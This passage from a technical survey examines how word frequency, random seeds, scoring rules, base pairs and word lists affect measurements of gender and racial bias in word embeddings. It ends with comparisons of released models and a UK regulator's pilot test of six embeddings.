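As *he* became rarer, frequent words scored as more female in skip-gram embeddings, while other words' scores hardly changed. In fastText embeddings, words of every frequency scored as more female, until all of them had a female bias.

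GloVe changed the most. Frequent words moved toward *she*, which was now the more common pronoun, and rare words toward *he*. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. Words that are gendered by definition, such as *daughter* and *grandpa*, shifted in the same way.

The results for ethnicity and affluence were very similar. Duplicating sentences also changed the scores, even though the duplicates contained no new information about Europeans or poor people.

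The deletions are a less clean test. The remaining sentences with *he* are a random sample, so *he* keeps the same mix of contexts. But the deletions remove up to 11.8 million of the corpus's 78 million sentences, including many uses of *his* and *him*, which could make other words' contexts less male. This could account for part of the shift toward *she*, but it doesn't explain why rare words moved toward *he* in GloVe.

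When the researchers made *she* rarer instead, GloVe and skip-gram behaved as expected from the first experiment, but fastText did not. The researchers write that they have no hypothesis as to why.

### How frequency could affect the tests on names

The experiments above score one word at a time. WEAT compares two sets of target words, so part of the distortion can cancel. Write h(X, A) for the part of the average cosine between lists X and A that comes from frequency alone. It adds this much to the gap between the two target sets:

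[h(X, A) − h(X, B)] − [h(Y, A) − h(Y, B)]

The total is zero if the two target lists have matching frequencies, which makes the brackets equal, or if the two attribute lists do, which makes each bracket zero. Frequency can therefore distort the gap only when the two target lists differ in frequency and the two attribute lists do too.

In T3 to T5, the name lists and the pleasant and unpleasant word lists are probably both unbalanced in frequency. As van Loon and colleagues argue, African American names and unpleasant words are often the rarer lists, so frequency alone could make their embeddings more similar.

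This could explain why GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia showed strong racial bias when CBOW and fastText vectors showed none, since GloVe has the clearest tendency to place rare words close together. This is an inference, because none of these studies ran the name tests on shuffled text, and the shuffling experiments left out CBOW. Some evidence also suggests that the problem isn't limited to GloVe. Racial bias appeared in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and van Loon and colleagues found their frequency effect in CBOW.

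The most direct evidence on names is still the study of tweets from US metropolitan areas. None of its five correlations with WEAT stayed significant after a control for name frequency. All five stayed significant after a control for poverty, education, population and region, and two did after a control for the percentage of Black residents. Black names make up a larger share of the test names in areas with more Black residents, so WEAT finds more anti-Black bias where fewer Black Americans live. This would also explain why racial resentment and segregation correlated with WEAT in the unexpected direction, if both are higher where more Black Americans live.

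Van Loon and colleagues call the detected bias a complete methodological artifact, which goes a little further than their data. For residential segregation, the coefficient was −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency, though only the first was significant. They also didn't alter the text, so name frequency could correlate with differences in what people write. Randomly deleting tweets with European American names until both sets of names are equally common would be a stronger test.

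### Removing particular documents

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. They use estimates because deleting each of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles in turn, retraining and comparing the scores would take far too long. Chance differences between training runs would also hide the effect of a single article.

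Their shortcut uses the structure of GloVe. Deleting a document lowers some co-occurrence counts. If the context vectors and the b terms stay fixed, each word's vector depends only on that word's own row of counts, so it can be updated separately:

new w ≈ w − H⁻¹(g′ − g)

Here g is the gradient of GloVe's error for the word, which points in the direction where the error grows fastest. After the deletion, the gradient is g′. H is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the vector moves. Only the test words that appear in the deleted document need new vectors. The document's estimated contribution is the difference between the old and new WEAT scores.

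Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by deleting sets of documents and training five new embeddings after each deletion. Predicted and measured scores agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985, although the estimates were too small when a score changed sign.

The original science and arts score (T8) for the *Times* was 1.14. Deleting 1,000 articles chosen by this method, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the score's sign. Deleting 10,000 articles chosen for their effect on GloVe also cut the score of a CBOW embedding from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors did about as well as before on word analogies, a common test of quality. Deleting 10,000 random articles made no significant difference in any of six attempts.

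Most of the 50 most influential articles affect the score in a way that makes sense. For example, obituaries of male astronomers raised it, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" lowered it. Some influential articles contain none of the science or arts test words, only synonyms for them near male or female words, so counting only the test words would miss these articles.

Many of the influential articles are about astronomy or contain *hers*. *Astronomy* and *hers* are the rarest words in their lists. Across the test words, the logarithm of frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far a word's relative position moved. WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight, so *hers* counts as much as *her*, even though *hers* occurs 5,706 times in Valentini and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia and *her* occurs 3.7 million times.

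A difference in measured bias between two newspapers, or between two years of one newspaper, could therefore come from a few articles that contain rare test words. This may explain the jump in the math and arts score between two years of Arabic news, though the researchers did not trace it to particular articles.

### Scores from counts

One way to avoid the distortion is to leave out the vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, count how often a word occurs near female words and near male ones. Their score comes from pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

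score = log [p(word | female words) / p(word | male words)]

Each p is the word's share of all the neighbors of the female or male words, so the greater frequency of *he* has little effect on the score. *Nurse* scores 1.32 in Wikipedia, which means that a neighbor of a female word is about 3.7 (e^1.32) times as likely to be *nurse* as a neighbor of a male word is. A difference between cosines can't be read directly as a ratio of probabilities.

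The score also comes with a confidence interval. If f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the word occurs near female and male words, the 95% interval is roughly

score ± 1.96 √(1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

The interval is wide when the counts are small. In one of the debate collections, African American names shared a sentence with unpleasant words 14 times and with pleasant words 5 times. The same formula gives an interval that extends by a factor of 2.8 in each direction. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent and a single article can repeat the same combination many times.

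The count-based score agreed with US statistics about as well as the vector-based scores did. Its correlation with women's share of each occupation was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. For names used by both sexes, the correlation was 0.78 for the count-based score and 0.75 for both skip-gram and GloVe. In the later shuffling experiment, the count-based score did not clearly depend on frequency, but it leaned slightly male at every frequency.

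The main drawback of counting is that it captures only direct co-occurrences. If a text often mentions midwives near *Mrs* and *mother* but rarely near the listed female words, the score will miss most of the association. Adding synonyms to the lists helps, but someone has to think of the right ones. Brunet and colleagues compared a count-based version of WEAT with the GloVe version on 2,000 random sets of words and found an r² of 0.725. The two methods differed much more in how well they identified influential documents. In a small Wikipedia corpus, deleting the ten articles that the count-based method picked lowered the science and arts score by 4%, while deleting the ten that the GloVe-based method picked lowered it by 40%.

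Count-based scores also describe the text, while an auditor may need to check the embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured gender association in Wikipedia text and in skip-gram vectors trained on it. For 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of the association was 0.25 in the text and 0.45 in the vectors. For *nurse*, it was 0.19 in the text and 1.05 in the vectors. The average for 200 neutral words hardly differed between the two. A score from counts alone would miss the amplification for stereotyped words, which the researchers attribute to words that share neighbors without occurring together.

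### Corrections that keep the vectors

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a score of their own, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a gender base pair, such as *man* and *woman*, with vectors x and y, it is

w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

Cosine divides by the lengths of x and y separately. Because vectors of frequent words tend to be longer, a difference in frequency between x and y can create a gender score for a neutral word. RIPA does not divide by the two lengths separately. If skip-gram reproduced its targets exactly, RIPA would be proportional to the logarithm in the count-based score, but real vectors only approximate those targets. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test RIPA on shuffled text. RIPA also has no significance test, because they argue that significance depends on how often the words occurred together, which can't be determined from the vectors alone.

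The simplest correction is to choose attribute lists with similar average frequencies. In their follow-up, Valentini and three colleagues also suggest duplicating documents until the lists' frequencies are balanced, but they note that this is hard when each list has several words. Duplicating documents would also change the frequencies of all the other words in them.

Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, keep the GloVe vectors and estimate an error for each one. They treat a word's vector as the result of a regression on its row of co-occurrence counts, with the context vectors fixed. In a century of American English texts, the errors were steadily smaller for more frequent words. A researcher can use these errors to calculate the uncertainty of a bias score and see whether rare words make it too uncertain to use. But the errors measure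 only noise, so a score can have a narrow interval and still be distorted if the algorithm systematically places rare words close together.

Another common check retrains the embedding on random samples of the documents. This measures how much a word's vector depends on which documents are included, rather than how well the vector fits the counts. If a rare word is used in the same way across many documents, it can look stable even though its vector fits the counts poorly. A common word found in only a few documents can look unstable because many samples leave those documents out.

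Whitening, which Ono and colleagues used to correct crowded vectors, might also reduce the frequency effect, though they did not test this. Whitening evens out the variation between directions, and in skip-gram vectors from shuffled Wikipedia, the two directions with the most variation follow word frequency.

### Names in neural language models

Retraining a large neural model on altered text takes much more computation than retraining GloVe, so the evidence for these models is mostly correlational. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 US first names occurred in the training text of four models, or in reconstructions of it. In Wikipedia, the median white male name occurred 28,455 times and the median Black female name 1,566 times.

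They then measured how closely each minority name was associated with pleasant words. In BERT, more frequent names had a stronger association when the 25-word attribute lists were used (rank correlation 0.49), but not with the 8-word lists (−0.02). In GPT-2, the correlation was close to zero with both. More frequent female names were also more closely associated with family in BERT, so higher frequency went with less racial bias but more gender bias in that model.

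Frequency still matters in recent models. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between two names to complete a sentence tend to pick more popular names and names more stereotypically associated with white people. Popularity mattered more than race, but less than gender, age or which name came first. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models judge more accurately whether one sentence follows from another when the right answer agrees with a pattern in word frequencies. Neither result comes from vectors, so neither shows that frequency distorts similarity in current text embedding models.

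Similarity between text embeddings can depend on text length as well as meaning. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and measured how similar they were to each other. Average similarity rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150 words with the BGE model, but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with the mpnet model.

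## Repeated training and agreement between scoring rules

Training the same algorithm twice on the same text rarely gives exactly the same bias score. Training starts from random vectors, and word2vec also picks its noise words at random, so the cosines within a small group of words can differ considerably between runs. Brunet and colleagues therefore tested their estimates in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* by deleting sets of articles instead of single ones. They also point out that many programs are fully repeatable only on a single processor thread, so fixing the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) doesn't always make two runs identical.

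Psychologists expect a score to be repeatable before anyone interprets it. They call this reliability and distinguish it from validity, because a measure can be consistently wrong, as with bathroom scales that always add five kilograms. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) reports that research on language technology has no agreed standard for the evidence a bias measure needs, and that earlier studies had found various measures brittle, contradictory or unreliable.

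### Three kinds of reliability and three scoring rules

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, a 2021 paper by Du, Fang and Nguyen, applies three ideas from psychological measurement to word vectors. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repetitions of the same measurement, here on embeddings that differ only in their random seed. Inter-rater consistency is agreement between judges, here the scoring rules (the formulas that turn vectors into a bias score). Internal consistency is agreement between the parts of one measurement, such as the eight math words of T7.

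Du and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe on three corpora, with 32 random seeds for each pairing, which makes 192 embeddings. Two corpora contain the 2014 posts and replies from the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, and the third is WikiText-103, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles. They scored several lists of words, from 76 occupations up to the full vocabulary, with 23 gender base pairs, such as *he* and *she* or *father* and *mother*. For a word w and a base pair with male word m and female word f, the three scoring rules are:

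word association = cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

RIPA = w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

neighborhood score = (male-leaning neighbors − female-leaning neighbors) / 100

Word association is WEAT's score for a single word w, with one attribute word on each side. RIPA, introduced in the previous section, doesn't divide by the length of w's vector, so words with long vectors can get large scores. The neighborhood score is the share of the 100 words closest to w that lean male, minus the share that lean female, with each word's lean determined by word association. With 60 male-leaning and 40 female-leaning neighbors, w scores 0.20. Gonen and Goldberg proposed this rule in 2019 because they found that stereotyped words still clustered together after a correction had removed their direct link to *he* and *she*.

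### Scores from 32 random seeds

The study measures agreement between seeds with the intraclass correlation. Put the scores in a table with a column for each seed and a row for each thing scored. In simplified form, the intraclass correlation is

variance between rows / (variance between rows + variance within rows)

It is near 1 when the columns repeat each other and near 0 when the differences between rows are small compared with the noise. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

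Most words and base pairs had reliability scores above 0.6, whichever scoring rule Du and colleagues used. For skip-gram trained on WikiText-103, only 0.01% of the 10,000 most frequent English words, or about one word, fell below 0.5. In the full vocabulary, the share was 0.1%. Singular base pairs such as *boy* and *girl* were more reliable than plural pairs such as *boys* and *girls*.

The intraclass correlation for a word is easy to misread, because a word looks more reliable when its scores differ more between base pairs. In the table for one word, the rows are the 23 base pairs, so the correlation measures whether every seed gives the same pattern across base pairs. Suppose that changing the seed moves each score for *nurse* by about 0.02. If the scores from different base pairs have a standard deviation of 0.06, the correlation is 0.90. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the correlation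 drops to 0.20, although the noise from the seed is the same. The figures for base pairs are closer to what an auditor needs, because there the rows are words, and a high value means that each new embedding scores the words in much the same way.

Everyone who scores the same released file of vectors gets the same result, but the file is only one of many that training could have produced, so another training run could have given a different score. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) accounts for this by training ten embeddings with each method and listing the lowest, median and highest RIPA score for every word.

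### Low agreement between highly correlated rules

The three scoring rules agreed poorly, with low intraclass correlations for most words and most base pairs on all three corpora. Yet Du and colleagues also report that word association scores correlate at 0.92 with RIPA scores and at 0.90 with neighborhood scores, and that RIPA and neighborhood scores correlate at 0.84.

Both findings can be true because an ordinary correlation doesn't depend on the units of the scores, while the intraclass correlation does. If one rule gives three words 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another gives them 1, 2 and 3, the ordinary correlation is 1. The version of the intraclass correlation that the study uses for scoring rules is the average covariance between rules divided by their average variance. In this example it is 0.20. Adding a constant to all of one rule's scores doesn't change it, but multiplying them all by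 ten does.

The real rules differ in scale. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored about 48,000 frequent words in the Google News word2vec vectors for *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. The scores had standard deviations of 0.053 for word association, 0.239 for RIPA and 0.431 for the neighborhood score. With those spreads and the three correlations above, the intraclass correlation would be 0.48, in the "poor" range. Even if the three rules correlated perfectly, it could not exceed 0.56.

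This calculation uses spreads from a different embedding, and the 2021 paper doesn't state whether the scores were first put on a common scale. If they were, the low values need another explanation. It may be that the ordinary correlations are computed across words, while a word's intraclass correlation is computed across base pairs. The scoring rules could all rate *nurse* as more female than *engineer* but differ in which base pair gives *nurse* its most female score.

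To avoid the problem of units, Zhang and colleagues compared only the direction of the scores for 320 professions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Word association and RIPA usually agreed on which way a profession leans, with an average kappa of 0.83 when they used the same base pair. The neighborhood score often differed from both, with a kappa of 0.48 with word association and 0.49 with RIPA.

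### What predicts reliability

Du and colleagues then used a regression to find out why some words have more reliable scores than others. The table breaks down this variation in reliability.

| Source of the variation | Reliability across seeds | Agreement between rules |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the word and, for seeds, the scoring rule | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Algorithm | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| Corpus | 1.1% | 2.7% |
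| Unexplained | 48.2% | 48.4% |

These percentages are shares of the variance in reliability, so they don't measure how much the algorithm or the corpus affects bias. The 1.1% for the corpus means that words' bias scores were about as repeatable on Reddit as on Wikipedia, but the scores themselves could still be completely different.

The figures for the algorithm are also less certain than they look. The regression covers thousands of words but only two algorithms, skip-gram and GloVe, so the 18% and the 43% both reflect a single comparison. The two algorithms also ran with different settings. Skip-gram used a window of 5 words and 5 passes over the text, while GloVe used a window of 15 words and 15 passes. Du and colleagues warn that their results don't necessarily show which algorithm is more reliable. Differences in units could again account for part of the 43%. If one algorithm produces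 longer vectors, its RIPA scores grow but its word association scores don't, which would change the agreement between the two scores.

The small share attributed to the corpus is also uncertain, because there were only three corpora. The paper gives WikiText-103 as 527 million tokens, but *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) counts 99 million words in the same training set. If that count is right, the three corpora were fairly similar in size, and the regression could hardly detect an effect of corpus size.

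The stability of a word's vector predicted its reliability across seeds better than any other word feature tested. To measure stability, the researchers rotated one embedding onto another, using the same kind of mapping that aligns two languages, and took the cosine between each word's two vectors. Frequent words were also more reliable. The choice of scoring rule explained only 0.4% of the variance in reliability, so switching rules would do little to reduce noise between seeds.

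### Consistency within a word list

For internal consistency, the study uses Cronbach's alpha, the standard check on whether the items of a questionnaire belong together. For t items,

α = t/(t − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

Alpha is 0 when the items are unrelated and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together, because their total then varies much more than they do separately. Most of the six lists that Du and colleagues took from WEAT reached an alpha of 0.7, the usual threshold, and so did the set of 23 base pairs. The math words were an exception in some corpora. Their alpha was high on AskScience but low on AskHistorians, where it also varied a lot with the algorithm and the scoring rule.

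Alpha rises with the number of items, so a set of base pairs can reach an alpha of 0.7 even if any two of them often disagree. If t items all have the same variance and an average correlation of r, alpha equals tr/(1 + (t − 1)r). Eight words then need an average correlation of only 0.23 to reach 0.7, and 23 base pairs need only 0.09.

Another weakness of the calculation for word lists is that it can find consistency among unrelated words. It checks whether the words' scores rise and fall together from one base pair to the next, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the words measure bias in the same concept. If *John* and *Mary* make nearly every word look more male than *guy* and *gal* do, however, the scores of any eight words will rise and fall together. Running the same calculation on random lists would show how much of the consistency comes from the base pairs.

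### Changing the base pair

Zhang and colleagues tested ten standard base pairs one at a time on the 320 professions. Under RIPA, *surgeon* leans male when the base pair is *she* and *he* but female when it is *woman* and *man*. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs under word association and RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under the neighborhood score. The table gives their overall results, with agreement again measured by kappa.

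| | Word association | RIPA | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on direction across the ten base pairs | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Changes of base pair that moved a score by at least one standard deviation | 69% | 66% | 71% |
| Agreement between a profession and its plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between a profession and its form in capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

About two-thirds of the changes of direction moved a profession's score by at least a full standard deviation, so they can't all be explained by scores close to zero, where a change of direction means little. The direction can also depend on the form of the word. For example, when word association is used with *she* and *he*, *surgeon* leans male and *surgeons* leans female.

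Geometry explains much of the disagreement. Each base pair defines a direction, m − f, and the average cosine between the ten directions is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That cosine is very high for word vectors, where random pairs of words average 0. Even so, if word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two base pairs 60 degrees apart would disagree on the direction of bias for a third of the words (60/180). When Zhang and colleagues replaced *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* in RIPA, the measured bias of 28% of the professions changed direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that this replacement would have a negligible effect.

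Capitalization alone can have a large effect. Under word association, the directions from *she* and *he* agreed only moderately well with those from *She* and *He* (0.65), and the agreement between *gal* and *guy* and *Gal* and *Guy* was close to chance (0.03), perhaps because *Guy* is also a first name.

These results are consistent with the high alpha for the 23 base pairs. Averaging over many pairs cancels much of what is peculiar to each, so the average can be fairly stable even when the single pairs are not. The choice of base pair matters most for studies that use only one. Zhang and colleagues consider the choice of base pair more important than the choice between word association and RIPA.

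Using several pairs to find one gender direction can also fail. Schröder and colleagues (2024) computed the direction along which 25 gender pairs in BERT vary most. It mainly reflected two unusual pairs. A direction computed without them represented the other 23 much better.

### Changing the word lists

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias. The lists cover gender, race, social class, religion and other subjects, although Du and colleagues call them gender base pairs. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research. Some lists contain the stereotype they are meant to detect. One for ugliness includes *fat* and *wrinkled*, and one for domestic work includes *mom*, so a corpus would link women to housework by definition.

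To show how the choice of word list can change a conclusion, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies do. They compared six published lists of female words with a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar for all six lists in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so the two genres looked the same with some lists and clearly different with others.

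Some pairs of word lists hardly differ. *Harris*, for example, appears in a list of Black surnames and a list of white surnames, both drawn from US data. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the contrast between two lists and measured how far apart the lists' words fell in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but the two surname lists scored 0.05, so a bias score built on them would be mostly noise.

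The order of the words can also affect methods that match them in pairs. When the researchers shuffled the gender pairs so that *she* was no longer paired with *he*, the vectors no longer had one dominant gender direction. With word pairs for social class, such as *richest* and *poorest*, shuffling produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the intended pairing did, so an auditor who used that statistic to confirm the method would have preferred the shuffled pairs.

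Resampling the word lists shows whether a difference between corpora is larger than the uncertainty from the choice of words. Mirzaev and colleagues did this for GloVe vectors trained on several Reddit forums, drawing new samples of the gender words and the neutral words. The politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between samples (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by more than that variation would explain (p < 0.001).

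Researchers still rely on hand-picked word lists for comparisons like these. *BhashaKritika* (2025) uses WEAT with hand-picked words for caste, gender, race, region and religion to compare synthetic Hindi training text in several styles, such as textbooks and blog posts.

### Whether WEAT overstates or understates bias

In 2019, Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They pointed to the extreme effect sizes of tests with one word per target set, and to the bias that WEAT finds in neutral words because frequent attribute words have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 1 with each of two attribute words. If the common attribute word has length 2.5 and the rare one has length 2, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.25. The difference of 0.05 makes the neutral word appear biased toward the rare attribute word, and it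 comes entirely from dividing by vector length.

This shows that WEAT can report bias where the text has none. But "overestimates" is too narrow, because the same division hides part of the bias when a word really leans toward the common attribute word. The objection about single words is also weaker for the longer lists that WEAT normally uses.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, give an example of the opposite error. In BERT, comparing *footballer* and *bishop* with *hairdresser* and *sociologist* gave an effect size of 1.73 on a gender test. Replacing *sociologist* with *nurse*, which has a more extreme individual gender score, changed the effect size to −0.09. Strong leanings of individual words must have canceled out within the groups, because WEAT detects only bias that matches how the tester grouped the words.

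They propose a score called SAME, which avoids this by dropping the groups. It takes the difference between the average male and average female attribute vectors, measures each word's cosine with that difference, and averages the absolute values. For a test with a known answer, they trained BERT further on sentences about 258 occupations, choosing in advance the probability that each occupation appeared with a male pronoun. They made 66 sets of these probabilities and trained five models on each, 330 in all.

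Models with the same intended bias should get the same score. The spread of the word scores differed between the five models by 15% on average with WEAT's word score, 12% with SAME and 31% with Direct Bias, which measures how closely words align with a gender direction. Asking the models to fill in the missing pronoun gave the most consistent results, with a difference of 10%. Schröder and colleagues also scored random halves of the occupation list. WEAT's effect size changed by 4% of its range, or about 0.16, while the other scores changed by about 0.2% or less. The other scores may look more stable than they are if real models use only a small part of their range.

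SAME also has a drawback. It averages absolute values, which never cancel out, so even purely random vectors are expected to score above 0. The expected score is about 0.08 for vectors of 100 numbers and about 0.05 for vectors of 300. Mirzaev and colleagues observed this kind of decline in Direct Bias, which also averages absolute values. As they lengthened the vectors, the score and the average similarity of random word pairs both fell steadily, so they doubt that longer vectors contain less bias.

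WEAT's word scores are also hard to compare between models, because the largest score a word can get equals the distance between the average male and average female attribute vectors, which depends on the model. In 2024, Schröder and colleagues reported distances from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure probably comes from unscaled vectors, because their formula first scales every attribute vector to length 1, which limits the distance to 2. Even within that limit, a word score of 0.1 could be half the maximum in one model and a tenth of it in another.

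### Small and noisy historical collections

Historians and social scientists often study collections far smaller than Wikipedia, where chance has more influence. Antoniak and Mimno used 8,888 *New York Times* articles with 7.2 million words. Historical newspapers add another difficulty because software has to turn scanned pages into text. Borenstein (2024) explains in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* that worn paper, complicated layouts and old typefaces cause errors in individual letters. A misread word gets its own vector, which leaves fewer occurrences of the correct spelling. Correcting all unusual spellings automatically is risky because some reflect how particular groups wrote.

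*Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023), by Borenstein, Stanczak and colleagues, tests the embeddings before measuring any bias. The researchers trained each candidate model five times and compared every word's 20 nearest neighbors between runs. They divided the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined, so if two runs share 10 of a word's 20 neighbors, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. They also checked how often a misspelled word appeared among the five nearest neighbors of the correct one, and used both results to choose the model for the bias tests.

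Requiring stable neighbors is sensible, because the stability of a word's vector was a good predictor of how reliable its bias scores were. But repeated runs on one collection show only the effect of chance in training, since every run uses the same documents. Antoniak and Mimno trained their models on 20 random samples of each collection, so the documents varied too.

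## Comparisons of released models, from word vectors to current text embedders

Most auditors score embedding models that someone else has published, and many comparative studies do the same. These models differ in algorithm, training text, amount of text and vector length, so a gap between two scores has at least four possible causes that the comparison alone can't separate. Lauscher and Glavaš reduced this problem by using Wikipedia text for both GloVe and fastText, and found GloVe biased on every test and fastText on only some.

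### Seven and fifteen sets of word vectors

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) compared a typical selection of seven sets of vectors. The last column shows the average score on nine standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

| Algorithm | Training text | Tokens | Numbers per vector | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 100 billion | 300 | 0.48 |
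| GloVe | Wikipedia and Gigaword | 6 billion | 300 | 0.47 |
| GloVe | Twitter | 27 billion | 200 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | Common Crawl, small | 42 billion | 300 | 0.49 |
| GloVe | Common Crawl, large | 840 billion | 300 | 0.49 |
| fastText | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 300 | 0.57 |
| fastText | Wikipedia, web pages and news | 16 billion | 300 | 0.58 |

Only GloVe's two Common Crawl sets come close to a controlled comparison, because they share an algorithm, a vector length and a type of source.

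Rozado built an axis for each social contrast by subtracting the combined vector of one group's words from the other group's. He then measured where 3,623 words that a standard lexicon labels positive or negative fall along each axis, and correlated their positions with the labels. In most of the seven sets, positive words lay closer to the female end of most gender axes. The exception was an axis made of first names, which gave a nearly neutral result in five sets. In most sets, negative words lay closer to names popular among African Americans.

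Rozado describes the gender result as often the reverse of what earlier papers had reported, but the two findings are compatible. His test measures links with pleasantness, while the best-known gender tests measure links with careers, math and science, so an embedding can place women closer than men to both *kind* and *home*.

The results from the seven sets correlated at 0.77 on average, and Rozado concludes that the sets independently capture similar associations. "Independently" is too strong, because three of the sets come from Common Crawl and two include Wikipedia. A high correlation also doesn't show that the associations were equally strong. The p-values add little, because with 3,623 words a correlation of 0.033 is significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests.

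GloVe's Twitter vectors were the only set without an overall gender association. They also had the lowest quality. On one word-similarity test, their correlation with human judgments was 0.15, while the other sets reached 0.39 to 0.46. That fits the suspicion that noisy vectors partly explain the low WEAT scores on tweets. However, these quality tests use standard English, so vectors also score lower for reflecting how people write on Twitter.

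Removing a random quarter of the words that define an axis hardly changed Rozado's results, and removing three-quarters often weakened them but rarely reversed them. Scores based on a single gender base pair are much less stable, so there is good reason to use long word lists, provided that the words in each list describe the same group.

*An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Sesari, Hort and Sarro, 2022) is the largest of these comparisons and covers 15 released sets of word vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText. Sesari, Hort and Sarro chose the sets and four bias measures after surveying 37 publications. The measures were WEAT, Direct Bias, the Embedding Coherence Test and SemBias, which checks whether the direction from *he* to *she* matches a stereotyped word pair better than a pair that is gendered by definition. fastText was the least biased in 8 of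 12 cases, and vectors with fewer dimensions had more bias.

The fastText result doesn't hold on every test. On Wikipedia text, fastText had lower WEAT scores than GloVe on the tests with African American names but higher scores on those with flowers, instruments, and math and arts. A ranking of algorithms therefore depends on which tests it includes, and a different selection could put fastText last.

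The Arabic experiments give some support to the finding on vector length, since vectors with more dimensions scored lower on two tests. For Direct Bias, part of the effect is probably mechanical, because it averages absolute cosines, which are larger in fewer dimensions even for random vectors. WEAT avoids this because positive and negative cosines cancel in its averages.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's test of six embeddings

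In January 2025, the UK's financial regulator published *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note on embeddings that banks and insurers might use in chatbots and document search. In it, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) tested three sets of word vectors (GloVe, word2vec and spaCy) and three neural models (BERT, GPT-2 and SBERT, a small model built for comparing sentences). They restricted all six to a shared vocabulary of 58,264 words and ran ten WEAT tests on gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background.

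They report no significant evidence that any of the six associates men with work and women with home and family, or associates men with senior positions. The table shows the effect size for both tests, with the p-value in brackets. It also gives the results of 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to …". The researchers judged whether each completion was biased and whether it made sense.

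| Embedding | Gender and work/family | Gender and seniority | Biased analogies | Incorrect analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.55 (0.995) | −0.81 (1.00) | 17 | 33 |
| word2vec | −0.57 (0.996) | −0.50 (0.987) | 19 | 22 |
| spaCy | −0.49 (0.991) | −0.32 (0.921) | 24 | 26 |
| SBERT | −0.27 (0.890) | −0.54 (0.994) | 4 | 4 |
| BERT | 0.09 (0.350) | −0.38 (0.959) | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-2 | −0.03 (0.544) | −0.03 (0.544) | 5 | 88 |

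In a one-sided test, p-values this close to 1 mean that GloVe, word2vec and spaCy do have an association between gender and work or family, but in the opposite direction to the one tested. Which way the association runs is unclear because the note gives the word lists in two different orders. The main text lists the male words first, which would put men closer to family, but the appendix lists the female words first, which would put women closer to family, as expected.

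The disability test suggests that the appendix has the right order. GloVe scored −1.75 on disability and health, with a p-value of 1.00, and the note again describes this as no significant evidence. But *unhealthy*, *unfit* and *unwell* are in both the disability list and the poor-health list, and a word's cosine with itself is 1. The disability words must therefore lie closer to the poor-health words, so a negative score makes sense only if the disability words came first, as in the appendix.

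If the gender test followed the same order, the regulator's reassuring result would come from testing for the opposite of the stereotype. Reversing the test's direction would give p-values of about 0.005 for GloVe, 0.004 for word2vec and 0.009 for spaCy. On seniority, GloVe, word2vec, SBERT and BERT would all be significant.

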